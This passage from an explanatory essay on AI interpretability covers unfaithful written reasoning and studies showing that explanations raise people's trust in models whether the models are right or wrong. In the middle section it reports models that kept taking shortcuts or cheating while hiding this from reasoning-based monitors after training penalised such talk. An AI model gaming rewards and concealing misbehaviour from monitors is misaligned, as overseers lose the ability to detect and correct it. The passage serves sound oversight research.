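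People can also easily mistake information that a network contains for information that it uses. Even if a small program can read an applicant's age from the activity of a lender's network, age may not affect the network's repayment forecast. Researchers can find out only by changing that activity and checking whether the forecast changes, so even the best mechanistic evidence depends partly on observing outputs.

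Written reasoning is much easier to use, because many language models write out steps that anyone can read before they answer. But the steps may leave out what decided the answer. For example, hiring models reversed decisions after a change in the candidate's race or gender, and their written steps never mentioned either.

Training can make this worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in hidden shortcuts.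 Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had already reported the same effect in a deliberate experiment. A model heavily penalised for writing about cheating stopped writing about it but often went on cheating.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence of misbehaviour, because a model that describes taking a shortcut has probably considered one. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is much weaker evidence that the model didn't take one, and how weak depends on how developers trained the model. To find out whether a model takes shortcuts without mentioning them, people have to check what it did.

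### What people do with explanations

An accurate explanation helps only if it leads people to follow a model's advice more often when the advice is right and less often when it is wrong. In several experiments, explanations or other details about a model made people follow its advice more often whether it was right or wrong.

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to say which of two crowds was larger. Participants answered some questions without advice and others with a recommendation from a real model, given either alone or with short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and confidence in that recommendation. All four kinds of information made people agree more with the model, whether it was right or wrong. People also followed wrong advice on questions that most could answer correctly on their own, even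 when the videos showed that the model was unsure. Suresh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fake information about a model also increased agreement with it.

Whether this extra trust helps depends on how often the model is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, each of whom has one of two illnesses, and the model is right about 70 of them. If an explanation persuades the doctor to defer to the model in ten more of these cases, regardless of who is right, she will on average correct seven mistakes and make three new ones. If the model is right about only 30, she will on average correct three and make seven. The explanation would persuade her equally in both situations, so she would need a record of the model's results to know whether deferring to it helps.

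Being able to see how a model works does not necessarily help people judge its decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it weighted them. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates, but did not make better use of them. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

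This result counts against premise 3, because participants who had an exact, simple account of the model understood it better by one reasonable measure but were worse at noticing its mistakes. They did not estimate apartment prices for a living, however, and professionals might do better.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with advice from an ordinary model, and some with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.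 Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the advice added to or took away from that accuracy.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have helped a little with the biased model, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. Even a gain of about 7 points would not have undone the harm from the biased advice. Relying on doctors to spot a biased model from these maps would have been a serious mistake.

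Explanations may be more useful to people who audit a model than to people who work with it. Ribeiro's students were judging a classifier and looked at several of its predictions together, so they could see snow in one explanation after another. The clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time, and a strange patch on a single X-ray is easy to overlook. Before adopting a model, a hospital could have a radiologist look through several hundred heat maps and test any suspicion on new patients. It can also run a trial to see whether the maps help before it shows them to its doctors.
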